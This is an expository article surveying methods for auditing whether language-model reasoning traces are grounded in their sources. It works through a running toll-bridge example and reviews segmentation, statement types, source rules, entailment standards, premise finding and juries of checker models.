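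In the bridge example, the goal is to find the number of years in which a toll was collected, and the strategy is to subtract the first year from the last. T2 and T3 are steps that supply the dates. The subtraction 1968 − 1931 = 37 is an operation that a program can check. T5 doesn't contribute to the goal, so an auditor could see at once that the answer doesn't depend on it.

Huang and colleagues report that a general-purpose model can need 30 to 90 seconds for each stage of building this structure, so segmentation alone could take 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. They also show each auditor only the assigned segments, to prevent anyone from copying a company's full traces. This restriction makes grounding harder to judge. An auditor who received only T4 and the two dates could confirm the subtraction without learning that the start of the toll has no source.

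### Traces written in a checkable form

Developers can avoid much of the work of segmentation by having the model write in a checkable form from the start. The least intrusive way is to use a prompt. Pham and colleagues prompted their ten models to write separate steps with citations and got about four steps per trace. They needed no segmenter, but the models being audited determined how much went into each step.

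Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, went further and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write each step as a line of Python-like text with a name, inputs and outputs. Nobody runs these lines as code. In such a format, the bridge trace might look like this:

```
find_year("bridge opened")  -> 1931
find_year("toll began")     -> 1931
find_year("bridge closed")  -> 1968
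subtract(1968, 1931)        -> 37
```

The two claims in T2 now have separate lines. T5 has disappeared, since none of the permitted step names covers a reason.

Leng and colleagues used the format to test whether a model had followed a prescribed procedure. In their main task, the model calculated medical scores from a patient's notes and a list of rules. One hand-written audit compared the number of rules the model listed with the number it evaluated, and a mismatch usually meant that it had skipped one. About 14% of traces failed this audit, and 21% of those had the right answer, compared with 47% of the traces that passed. In a similar task with formulas, 49% of traces failed an exact check of the arithmetic, but their answers were right about as often as the others (84% against 83%), partly because the benchmark accepts answers within a margin.

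A second kind, the typicality audit, needs no hand-written rules. It fits a statistical model to the order of step names in many traces and flags unusual sequences. In the formula task, 72% of answers were correct in the third of traces that one such model scored as least typical, compared with 97% in the most typical third. But when Leng and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to use the format for the rules task, typical traces had correct answers less often than atypical ones (32% against 46%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

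None of these audits tests grounding. The second line of the bridge example has the correct form, and a program searching the context for "1931" would find it, but the auditor still has to check whether the context gives 1931 as the year the toll began.

The format had little effect on the model's average accuracy, which was 59.9% over ten benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for the same base model trained in a similar way on ordinary written reasoning. The model trained on the format did better on the medical calculations and worse on difficult science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). The format is less flexible than ordinary written reasoning, because each task needs its own vocabulary of steps and people have to write each task's procedural audits by hand.

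*VeryTrace* (2026) converts a trace into a structured form so that a program can run the calculations. Many deductions are hard to check this way and still need a language model. The conversion may also force some reasoning into coarse steps, so that one verdict again covers several claims.

### Long traces that double back

Cutting a trace into finer segments doesn't solve the problem of how to judge a statement that the model later corrects. Suppose the bridge trace contained "It closed in 1986. No, 1968." An auditor who judged each sentence separately would flag the first as a contradiction, even though the second corrects it. The auditor has to record the correction.

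Lee and colleagues use 14 kinds of link between segments, including links for starting a check, abandoning an approach and contradicting an earlier statement. They also label assumptions, such as "Suppose the toll began in 1931", so that an auditor can see which later steps hold only under that assumption. The reasoning models they studied checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace on average and their final answer 6.1 times. An audit that ignores such behaviour will probably count many errors that the model has already corrected.

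Finding the links is difficult. Traces from QwQ-32B on competition mathematics averaged about 456 segments, which gives more than 100,000 possible pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore asked a language model to find the incoming links for one segment at a time. They scored the results with F1, which penalizes both missed and false items and is 1 when there are neither. The best score was 0.865 for the roles of segments and 0.646 for the links, with a different model doing best on each. When the researchers corrected automatic labels instead of starting from scratch, the score for links was 0.869, but people who edit a plausible draft may leave some of its mistakes uncorrected.

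Other methods work with larger pieces. *ReasoningLens* (2026), a tool for viewing long traces, cuts them at verbal markers and groups the pieces into a tree with separate links for backtracking and detached checks. The tree may also help human auditors, because participants in a study reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) struggled to connect premises with conclusions when a trace corrected itself or branched.

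### Does segment size change the verdicts?

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Prasad and colleagues (2023) scored the same chains with three segment sizes. For swap errors, the correlation was 0.38 when each sentence was a step, 0.28 when each smaller unit was a step and 0.13 when the whole chain was one step. The smaller units also did worse than sentences on invented content, and the whole chain did worse than sentences on every type of error. The smaller units may have done worse because a step with only one unit contains no premises. The experiment used planted errors and an older NLI model, and it measured correctness, so sentences may not be the best choice for a current grounding audit.

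Huang and colleagues report a much larger effect. Their hierarchy reached an F1 of 0.89, while random cuts, two-sentence segments and segments of five to seven sentences all scored 0.40. But the test had only ten school mathematics problems. The three simpler versions also used a single language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the auditor, while the full system combined people, models and programs, so the gap may be due to better auditors. The same model scored 0.50 when it judged whole traces.

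No study seems to have compared segment sizes for grounding audits while keeping the traces, context and checker the same. *Graph of Verification* (2025) lets the user choose whether to check single statements or larger blocks. For ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with known errors, it used paragraphs and gave the checker all the earlier verified paragraphs as premises. Larger blocks require fewer checks but locate an error less precisely. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that even strong checkers have trouble finding the earliest error in a trace.

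Smaller segments also create more opportunities for false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 3% of good segments, and its mistakes are independent, a fully grounded trace passes 74% of the time when cut into 10 segments and 40% when cut into 30. The checker would have to be more reliable on small segments to make up for this.

The same trace can also get different average scores, depending on how it is cut and how strict the checker is. In the bridge trace, T1 only states a plan, which leaves four segments to score. If a strict checker rejects T2 as a whole, T4 also loses its support and only T3 is grounded, so the score is 25%. Splitting T2 adds a grounded segment, T2a, and raises the score to 40%. If a lenient checker accepts T2 as a whole, T4 passes too and the score is 75%.

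## Which statements need support, and from what source?

Those scores leave out T1 because it only states a plan. A plan such as "Next I'll subtract 1931, when the toll began, from 1968" is harder to leave out because it also contains the same unsupported claim as T2. Before checking anything, an auditor has to work out what each segment asserts and what support that kind of assertion needs.

| Kind of statement | Support it needs | Example |
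|---|---|---|
| Report of the context | A match in the context | T3; the first half of T2 |
| Inference | Premises from which it follows | T4 |
| Background knowledge | An outside source or a declared exemption | "Nobody pays to cross a closed bridge" |
| Plan or question | None, unless it contains a claim | T1 |
| Supposition | None, until a conclusion drops the "if" | "Suppose the toll began in 1931" |
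| Retracted claim | None, unless a later step still uses it | "It closed in 1986. No, 1968." |
| Recommendation | Facts, and a reason to act on them | "The town should bring back the toll" |

T1 needs no support. It presupposes that there was a toll, which the context confirms by mentioning the toll's abolition. T3 and the first half of T2 match the context. The second half of T2 needs an outside source because nothing in the context matches it, though this is easy to miss because it reads like another report. T5 needs an outside source for the repayment of the loan and for the claim that the repayment ended the toll.

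T4 is an inference from T2 and T3, but it also depends on the unstated premise that nobody pays to cross a closed bridge. That is why T4 stops counting in 1968, although the town didn't abolish the toll until 1970. Few people would want a citation for this premise, but an auditor who allows no common knowledge would have to reject T4 even if the context confirmed when the toll began. It helps to declare in advance what counts as common knowledge, because otherwise an auditor may excuse any claim that sounds familiar, including the claim that there was a toll from the first day.

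A recommendation depends on a view about what should be done, and documents often don't contain support for that view. For example, "The town shouldn't bring back the toll, because the loan is paid off" assumes that a toll should last only as long as the debt. The town's records might confirm that the loan is paid off, but someone still has to argue for the assumption.

Published schemes tend to be coarser than this table. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with the files on a personal computer, exempts only abstract planning steps from citing evidence. Any step that reports a file's content, combines sources, computes from them or contributes directly to the answer must cite evidence. In *VeryTrace*, an "assume" step declares a premise from the context rather than making a supposition. Every premise must come from the context or an earlier claim, so the format does not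 allow a premise from the model's memory.

### REVEAL: relevance, type, then correctness

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset with an influential early scheme for labelling reasoning steps. Annotators first decided whether a step was relevant to the question, and irrelevant steps did not count against the answer. They then labelled the step's type. An attribution step introduces knowledge that needs checking against an outside source, a logical step draws an inference from the question or earlier steps, and some steps do both.

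Annotators compared attribution steps with paragraphs from Wikipedia and labeled them fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory or unsupported. They marked logical steps correct or incorrect, but didn't judge a logical step that came after an incorrect one. When a step involved both attribution and logic, they judged each part assuming the other was correct. Judging the parts separately let different people do the two tasks, which was useful because checking a source and following an argument require different kinds of attention.

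If the three sentences about the bridge were the source, T2 would be unsupported. It wouldn't qualify as "partially attributable" because that label requires support for all of a step's important information, which here includes the start of the toll. T4 would be a correct logical step. T5 would probably count as irrelevant, so it wouldn't affect the verdict on the answer. Ignoring T5 makes sense if the only concern is whether the reasoning justifies 37 years, but a reader might still believe what it says about the building loan.

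REVEAL's main set has 704 questions, 1,002 answers from three models and 3,360 steps. The questions range from general knowledge and sports to rough numerical estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Five annotators judged each answer in each task. They found 87.5% of logical steps correct but only 43.8% of attribution steps fully attributable. Of the answers, 77.3% had at least one step that was not fully attributable, and 18.5% contained a logical error.

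These figures come from 2022 and 2023 models that answered without seeing the Wikipedia paragraphs, so they are weak evidence about current models working from documents. Many unsupported steps were also true. Of the 40 that Jacovi and colleagues examined, 21 were true and 19 were false. For 13 of the true steps, the search had found a relevant paragraph, but confirming the step took further reasoning or knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. For six other true steps, the paragraph was irrelevant.

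The automatic checkers did worse at checking logic than at checking sources, the reverse of the models that wrote the answers. Measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different labels, a natural language inference (NLI) model scored highest of all at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step (88.4) and lowest at deciding whether a step followed from earlier ones (47.3). Google's PaLM-2-L, a general language model, scored 85.9 and 77.6 on the same two tasks. So an auditor who knows a step's type can choose a better checker for it.

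The models were poor at recognising a step's type. PaLM-2-L did best, with a macro-F1 of 64.1, and the others scored between 27.3 and 52.3. Only about 1% of the steps combined both types, and macro-F1 gives that rare label as much weight as the common ones, so the scores may understate how well the models separated facts from inferences. Even with these errors, combining separate verdicts on the steps worked better than asking for one verdict on the whole answer, raising PaLM-2-L's score from 61.9 to 76.4.

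### Is there anything to check?

*When the Chain Breaks*, from March 2026, describes a system that finds errors in long traces and displays them to the user. The system first decides whether each sentence is verifiable, which is a simpler decision than REVEAL's. GPT-5 labels a sentence verifiable if it contains at least one claim that someone could check objectively, against outside sources or by logic. Sentences that contain only instructions, plans, opinions, hedging or comments on the reasoning are non-verifiable. GPT-5 also gives an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The later checks cover only the verifiable sentences.

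The system decides whether a sentence needs support separately from labeling what the sentence does, such as making a plan, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt. This is sensible because a plan can contain a factual claim. The date in a plan to subtract "1931, when the toll began" would otherwise go unchecked.

In the researchers' 13 test traces, 1,171 of 2,030 sentences (58%) counted as verifiable. The researchers don't report how accurately GPT-5 classified them. They cite a 2024 study by Majer and Šnajder as evidence that language models do this well, but that study was about which claims are worth checking. That is a different question, because many traces contain trivial arithmetic that can be checked but isn't worth checking.

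GPT-5 does more harm when it labels a claim as non-verifiable than when it labels a plan as verifiable. The claim drops out of the audit unnoticed, whereas the plan only wastes a check and perhaps raises a false alarm, which the user can dismiss. A cautious auditor would therefore keep doubtful cases in the audit.

Hedged claims need particular care. One participant in the study examined a trace in which the model DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many at-bats a certain Yankees player had in 1977. The model first gave some statistics with phrases like "but I'm not sure", then repeated them in later steps as settled facts, though it had found no new evidence. A checker who dismissed the original sentence as mere hedging would fail to check the claim that the later steps depended on.

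Annotations also differ in whether they include errors that the model later corrects. DeltaBench, the source of the 13 traces, can leave them out, but the annotators for *When the Chain Breaks* flagged them. Flagging them helps someone studying how a model reasons, but a reader checking whether the answer has support needs only the errors that the model never corrects.

### Three rules about sources

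Auditors who agree that a claim needs support can still reach different verdicts if they accept different sources. Suppose again that the town's records show a toll from the bridge's first day in 1931, and compare T2 with a version that starts the toll in 1935 and so gives an answer of 33 years.

| Rule | What may support a claim | "The toll began in 1931" | "The toll began in 1935" |
|---|---|---|---|
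| Closed | The context | Fails | Fails |
| Open | The context and outside sources | Passes if the auditor finds the records | Fails |
| Starting claims accepted | The context and the trace's own starting claims | Passes | Passes |

Pham and colleagues use a closed rule in GRACE, which is why the true fact about Bromma failed. Their "groundedness violation" category covers fabricated facts, outside knowledge and inferences that go beyond the evidence, so its size doesn't measure how often the models wrote something false.

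A finer set of labels helps. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a verifier labels each step as entailed, contradicted, not in the context or unverifiable, and a program then derives the answer from the verified steps alone. The verifier would label the second half of T2 "not in the context", so the program would have no starting year and could not reach 37. That is the right outcome if the answer has to come from those three sentences.

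A closed rule suits work on contracts, case files and other documents where the reader must be able to trace every claim to a page. It works poorly when the question goes beyond the text, which is why Pham and colleagues excluded such questions.

An open rule suits general questions, where the reader cares whether a claim is true, not whether it was in the prompt. Its verdicts depend on the quality of the search. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* looks up claims on the web and flags those with conflicting or missing sources. This catches more errors, but it would also flag the true date of the toll if the town had never put its records online.

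The search can also lead the system to reject a correct statement. One trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, which are the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. For example, 5 + 6 + 7 is 28 − 10. But the search returned a related claim that wasn't equivalent, and the system treated it as a refutation.

### Preparing the facts in advance

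An auditor can collect the relevant facts beforehand to avoid searching for them during the audit. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) does this for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The researchers had four language models list the facts that would help someone answer each question correctly. They then used clustering software to group similar facts and kept the most central one in each group. This left 112,780 facts for 14,043 questions, or about eight per question.

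An evaluator model then goes through the list for a question and marks each fact as correctly applied, misapplied or unused in the reasoning. If c is the number correctly applied, m the number misapplied and N the number on the list, the two main measures are

knowledge precision = c / (c + m)

knowledge recall = c / N

A third score, knowledge F1, is the harmonic mean of the other two. A smaller evaluator with 8 billion parameters, trained on labels from GPT-4o, reproduced those labels with an F1 of 96.3 for whether the reasoning applied a fact and 94.7 for whether it applied the fact correctly.

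The table gives results for four of the 13 models tested, in percent. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision, right | Precision, wrong | Recall, right | Recall, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 64.6 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.1 | 99.5 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0 | 98.2 | 60.9 | 75.8 | 49.1 |
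| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88.4 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 84.4 |

Models misapplied facts much more often when their answers were wrong. Precision behind right answers was close to 100%, which seems inconsistent with the many ungrounded steps behind right answers in GRACE. The open rule explains part of the difference, because it counts a true fact from memory in the model's favour. The evaluator also looks only for facts on the list, so an invented claim that matches none of them doesn't lower precision. A claim like T5 could go undetected. For the two DeepSeek models, Hwang and colleagues scored only the explanation that followed the model's longer thinking, so errors in the thinking didn't count either.

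Recall measures how much of the list a model used, not how well it supported its claims. One question was what a common nuclear fission reactor does. A model used three of the seven listed facts and correctly answered that the reactor heats water. Another was credited with all seven, including that reactors don't generate electricity directly, but then chose "generates electricity directly". When Hwang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to favour explanations with low recall, its recall fell from 82.0% to 74.4% but its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.6%.

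They also let the same model retry questions it had got wrong, this time with facts it had misapplied or left out. In cases where it had misapplied at least one fact, accuracy on the retry reached 66.2%. They take this as evidence that the measures identify what the model lacked. That may be right, but some of the listed facts nearly give away the answer, as in the reactor question.

The audit also depends on the accuracy of the list. GPT-4o, with web search, accepted 94.1% of about 4,000 listed facts. The researchers reviewed 100 of the facts it rejected and found 33 to be false, so they estimate that about 2% of the list is wrong. They report no similar review of the facts GPT-4o accepted, which could also include errors. The list is also a kind of reference, since someone has to prepare it for each question before the audit can begin.

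### Grounded but false

Under the third rule, the auditor accepts the starting claims and checks only whether the later steps follow from them. REVEAL's logical verdicts work this way. In one example, a model gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as a correct logical step. Likewise, an audit of the bridge trace would pass either 33 or 37 years, as long as the figure followed from the starting date the model invented.

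This rule is right for puzzles and hypothetical questions, whose premises are true by stipulation. It also helps someone who wants to find errors in an argument while another person checks the facts. It is a poor basis for acting on the answer, because every later step can rest on one false premise. An auditor who uses it should at least list the accepted claims, to show readers that the whole calculation depends on an unsourced date.

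The other two rules don't eliminate the problem, since the context can contain a misprint and a web page can be mistaken.

### Must the evidence prove the claim?

Auditors also differ on how strong the support must be. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some researchers require earlier steps to entail each new step, while others require only that they don't contradict it. The second standard is too weak for a grounding audit, since T2 and T5 would pass just because nothing in the context contradicts them. It is harder to choose between requiring entailment and accepting implied support, which only makes a claim plausible.

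The logical check in *When the Chain Breaks* is one of the stricter ones. It translates a step and its premises into formulas, and a solver rejects the step if the step relies on any unstated assumption, even a minor one. T4 would fail because it doesn't state that nobody pays to cross a closed bridge.

Requiring entailment would also rule out much sound clinical reasoning. If a patient's notes record sudden pain in one side and blood in the urine, a doctor may reasonably suspect a kidney stone and order a scan, even though the notes don't entail that there is one. Doctors who waited until the notes entailed a diagnosis could recommend hardly any tests, because tests are meant to settle what the notes leave open.

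Kohli and colleagues therefore accept both entailment and implied support when they audit clinical reasoning, and they use a separate prompt to assign the labels. They discard weak implied links between statements that are far apart in the trace. Even with implied support allowed, one audit found support for the model's early observations about a varicocele, a swelling of veins in the scrotum, but not for its later claim that the discomfort would resolve on its own or for its final recommendation. The audit also found no support for a statement about a narrowed urethral opening that physicians had labelled correct but incomplete.

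The objection to implied support is that it can count T2 as supported. A toll from the first day is plausible, because the context mentions the abolition of a toll and bridges often charge one from the start to pay for their construction. But the context would be the same if the town had introduced the toll in 1950 to pay for upkeep, and the answer would then be 18 years.

People find the boundary difficult too. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers they collected because annotators couldn't agree on at least one step. Among the disputed attribution steps, the most common complication was how much world knowledge or general inference to allow (about 26%), followed by how the labels were defined (about 24%).

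One way to reduce the conflict is to check whether the support is as strong as the wording, as GRACE does with its category of overreaching claims. Implied support can then be enough for "This is probably a kidney stone" but not for "This is a kidney stone." T2 would pass if it said the bridge probably charged a toll from the first day, but then T4 and the answer would have to say "probably" too.

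## How is a single step checked against its premises?

T4 reads "So tolls were collected for 37 years." That figure depends on the first and last years of collection, which are in T2 and T3. A human reader makes the connection almost without noticing, but an automatic auditor has to find T2 and T3 before it can check whether T4 follows from them.

### Finding the premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, from February 2025, introduced a method called PARC that does this for mathematical solutions. The premises of a step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

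F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1

F(sᵢ | Pᵢ \ {sⱼ}) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ

F is 1 if the given premises are enough to verify the step and 0 otherwise. The first condition ensures that the set of premises is sufficient, and the second excludes any unnecessary ones. The problem statement counts as step 0, so it can also be a premise. T2 and T3 meet both conditions for T4, because T4 needs the starting year from T2 and the final year from T3.

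More than one set of premises can meet the conditions. The context also dates the closure to 1968, so T2 and the context would work as well as T2 and T3. A test that compares a model's choice with a single labelled set may therefore count a good choice as a mistake.

The researchers tried two ways of finding premises with a language model. In the first, the model takes the question and the trace so far and lists all the premises of the next step at once. In the second, it classifies each earlier step separately as a premise or not. The second method needs n(n − 1)/2 queries for n steps, so a 30-step trace takes 435 queries instead of about 30.

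The pairwise method also gave worse results. On correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4o's precision (the share of its chosen premises that were right) fell from 89.4% to 75.3%, although its recall (the share of the right premises it found) rose from 93.7% to 99.0%. On solutions with planted errors, recall fell as well, from 94.7% to 79.4%. Models that saw one pair at a time often picked a premise of a premise. In the bridge trace, this would mean linking T4 directly to the opening date in the context, although T4 takes the date from T2.

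The next table gives the results for one query per step, in percent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

| Problems | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Llama 3.1 70B precision | Llama 3.1 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.9 | 94.4 | 81.3 | 97.6 |
| MATH | 69.4 | 89.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Orca-Math | 71.1 | 92.2 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| MetaMathQA | 75.5 | 90.4 | 73.1 | 96.5 |

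The researchers consider recall more important. If the list for T4 leaves out T2, the checker has a closing date but no starting date, so it can't confirm the 37 years, and every later step that uses T4 is affected too. If the list includes an extra premise, the checker can still verify the step.

But extra premises do some harm. PARC labels a sound step an accumulation error if any of its premises is wrong, so a single mistaken link to a wrong step is enough to give a sound step that label. Mistaken links are common, since precision is between 69% and 76% on three of the four problem sets.

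### Showing the checker only the premises

PARC checks each step with two queries. The first asks a language model to look for calculation errors in the step alone, and the second asks it whether the step is logically consistent with its premises. A program then follows the links from premises to steps to find steps that inherit an error. The researchers compared this with a single query in which the model saw the question and all the earlier steps, then labelled the current step as correct, a mathematical error, a logical error or an accumulation error.

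They report that accuracy rose by 6 to 16 points when the model saw only the premises. Their detailed results vary more widely. Qwen2.5-72B gained 17.5 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.3 on MATH. The following figures show the percentage of each kind of step that the checker labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Checker | What it saw | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Steps that inherit an error |
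|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Premises | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The largest gains are in the last column, where PARC used a program to assign the label from the links and the baseline relied on the model alone. Those gains probably come more from the links than from the shorter input. The fourth column, with gains of 14 and 7 points, is better evidence that restricting what the checker sees helps. Even there, PARC used two narrow questions and the baseline used one broad one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

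The restriction also made checkers reject more good steps. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on correct solutions to MATH problems fell from 96.2% to 77.9%.

Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the labels for both premises and errors. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. When they gave the checkers o1-preview's premises instead of the ones the checkers had found, accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.7% on GSM8K and rose from 79.4% to 82.9% on MetaMathQA. So missed premises were not the main reason the checkers failed.

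### Support as a probability

Once an auditor has the premises, the simplest check is to run a natural language inference (NLI) model on them. In ReCEval, Prasad and colleagues do this within a step, with p as its premises and c as its conclusion:

correctness = P_entail(p; c)

An entailment score is a model's estimate of the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A conclusion that is merely compatible with the premises gets a low score, as it should when checking for support. For example, "The bridge opened in 1931" would give little support to "The bridge charged a toll from the first day."

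But a strict entailment test penalises steps that leave out an obvious premise, as T4 does. Prasad and colleagues therefore offer a looser measure, pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(p → c) = −log g′[∅](c) + log g[p](c)

Here g[p](c) is the probability that a trained language model produces the conclusion given the premises, and g′[∅](c) is the probability that a second model produces it given an empty input. If the premises raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, PVI is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the premises don't change the probability, PVI is zero.

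PVI tolerates an unstated premise, but it measures how predictable a conclusion is, not whether the premises establish it. For example, T5 is "The toll was dropped because the building loan had been repaid," and its premise is "The toll was abolished at the reopening." A model is much more likely to produce T5 when given this premise than when given nothing, so T5 would probably get a positive score even though the premise gives no reason for the abolition.

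A third score looks for conflicts with anything that came before:

consistency = 1 − max_r P_contradict(r; c)

Here r ranges over the context and the earlier conclusions, so a single clear contradiction lowers the score. T2 and T5 would both score well because nothing contradicts them.

The last score measures how much a step helps the model reach its own answer â:

information gain = −log g′[s₁ … sᵢ₋₁](â) + log g[s₁ … sᵢ](â)

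Information gain also uses PVI, but gives the earlier steps to both models. T5 would add almost nothing, since the trace has already reached 37 years. T2 would probably score well because it supplies a starting date that the calculation needs, even though the date is invented. Information gain can therefore detect padding but not whether a step has support.

ReCEval did well on planted errors but much worse at matching people's ratings of the overall quality of model-written chains. Its scores correlated with those ratings at 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.22 on DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs, compared with 0.28 and 0.19 for the best earlier scores. Overall quality covers more than support, so some drop is unsurprising. But the PARC experiments found a similar drop when GPT-4o labelled individual steps. It was correct on 86.7% of steps in GSM8K solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in solutions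 with naturally occurring errors.

### Four labels for one link

Kohli and colleagues (July 2026) used a general language model for the local check because they considered existing NLI models unreliable on long, specialised reasoning with several premises. They gave the model a premise P and a proposed conclusion C and asked, "Using only P, is C established, weakly motivated, unsupported, or incompatible?" The four answers correspond to the labels entailment, implied, neutral and contradiction.

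Most of the prompt aims to prevent lenient verdicts. The model may not use any other step, assume that C is right because it comes later, or judge whether the whole answer is correct. Shared words or a shared topic don't count as support. The model can't choose entailment if C needs an intermediate step that P doesn't contain, or contradiction if C is merely unsupported. It writes a short rationale before giving its label.

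Here is how I would apply the prompt to the bridge trace.

| P | C | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | T3 | Entailment | T3 repeats a sentence of the context |
| Context | T2 | Neutral, arguably implied | The context gives the opening date but no start for the toll |
| Context | T5 | Neutral | The context mentions neither a loan nor a reason |
| T2 and T3 | T4 | Entailment | 1968 − 1931 = 37 |

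T2 is a hard case because the definitions overlap. The prompt's definition of "neutral" covers conclusions that add information P doesn't establish, but implied conclusions also do that. The two labels differ in whether P makes C a natural next step. Some models might label a toll from the first day as implied, but I prefer "neutral" because the context would read the same if the toll had started later.

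T4 gets its label only because P contains both T2 and T3, since neither alone gives both years. A very strict model might still label T4 "implied" because of the unstated premise about closed bridges. Either way, the label applies only to the link between T4 and its premises, so T4 can follow from T2 and T3 even though T2 has no support.

PARC selects the premises first, whereas Kohli and colleagues have the model label links from sets of one or two earlier segments and select the useful ones afterwards. A segment with k predecessors has k(k + 1)/2 such sets. Counting the context as the first segment, the bridge trace has 35 links in total, and a trace with 30 segments has 4,495.

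The limit of two premises also means a conclusion drawn from three earlier results can't be correctly labeled as entailed unless one segment contains two of those results. The context often does, because it counts as one segment regardless of length.

Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that their audit still depends on how a language model behaves. Their physicians labelled whole segments rather than individual links, so the results don't show how often the local labels were right.

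### How much should the checker see?

Pham and colleagues tested the checker on GRACE, their human-labelled set of reasoning steps, and varied its input. In the "all steps" version, the checker received the whole trace and labelled every step in one pass. In the "step by step" version, it received the current step and everything before it, and labelled only the current step. Both versions included the context, the question and the list of error types. A third version was like the first but left out the list, and the checker only labelled each step faithful or unfaithful. The scores are F1 for the faithful-or-unfaithful judgment.

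| Checker | All steps | Step by step | All steps, no error list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 75.6 | 68.7 |

Gemma did about ten points better when it judged the whole trace at once rather than step by step, while Qwen did one point worse. Two smaller models that Pham and colleagues had trained on GRACE data also did better with the whole trace, by 0.5 and 3.1 points, so an auditor would have to test each model separately. Working step by step raised Gemma's score for naming error types from 58.9 to 70.2 on the Wikipedia questions but lowered it from 58.1 to 48.7 on the logic problems.

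Removing the list of error types lowered the two models' scores by 8.7 and 5.9 points. One explanation is that a model given a list that includes overreaching claims will check for them. But without the list, the models also no longer had to name the error, and naming it may itself improve the verdict.

These results don't necessarily conflict with PARC's case for showing the checker less, because the two studies made different comparisons. PARC compared showing the checker only the premises with showing it all the earlier steps. Pham and colleagues compared showing all the earlier steps with showing the whole trace, and none of their checkers saw only the premises. The later steps that helped Gemma might also help a checker that otherwise sees only premises, but neither study tested that.

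In mathematics, a checker can safely ignore everything except the premises, because a valid deduction stays valid whatever else is true. But other information can often undermine a conclusion drawn from documents. Suppose a trace says that the toll began in 1931 and ended in 1970, and concludes that the town collected it for 39 years. A checker given only those two premises will find nothing wrong, because they don't mention the closure from 1968 to 1970. It would also miss what GRACE calls evidence neglect, in which a step overlooks something the context states.

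For grounding audits, it would make sense to give the checker the full context but only the earlier steps that serve as premises for the step being checked. A very long context would distract the checker with irrelevant material, so it would then need a search to find the relevant passages.

### Pooling several judges

A single checker misses errors, and an obvious remedy is to use several. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues give several language models the problem, the final solution and the full trace with numbered steps. Each model works alone and lists the defects it finds, giving for each a description, the steps concerned, a severity and a quotation as evidence. For example, one model found an error in a solution that claimed that, apart from 1, all the roots of a polynomial were smaller than 1 in absolute value. The claim fails in the simplest case, where the polynomial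 is r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2), which has −2 as a root.

The system then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, a judge reads the trace and all the lists, verifies the defects and merges them. In deliberation, the jurors debate the defects under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace. This restriction is meant to make the moderator less likely to steer the debate towards its own view of the solution, though Wang, Singh and colleagues did not test this separately.

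The system was scored on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems in which humans labeled each step. The metric, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of good steps accepted and the share of bad steps flagged, so a checker can't score well by accepting every step or flagging every step. The jury in this comparison was three runs of the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

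| Checker | Balanced F1 | Cost for 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single gpt-oss-120b run | 69.3 | not given |
| Jury with consolidation | 80.3 | $6.50 |
| Jury with deliberation | 82.3 | $12.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 | $79.13 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9 | not given |

On DeltaBench, which has longer traces from several fields, the same jury scored 61.5 with deliberation, while Opus scored 58.4 and the best single juror scored 55.7. On Hard2Verify, a jury that included GPT-5.4 scored almost no higher than GPT-5.4 alone.

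Simple voting, which counted a step as defective only if most jurors had flagged it, scored 9 to 26 points lower on balanced F1 than the jury's consensus. The jurors often flagged different steps, so the vote found only 38% to 63% of the defective steps. In the bridge trace, for example, one juror could object to T2, another to T4 because it relies on T2, and a third only to T5. Each step would then get one vote out of three, and the whole trace would pass.

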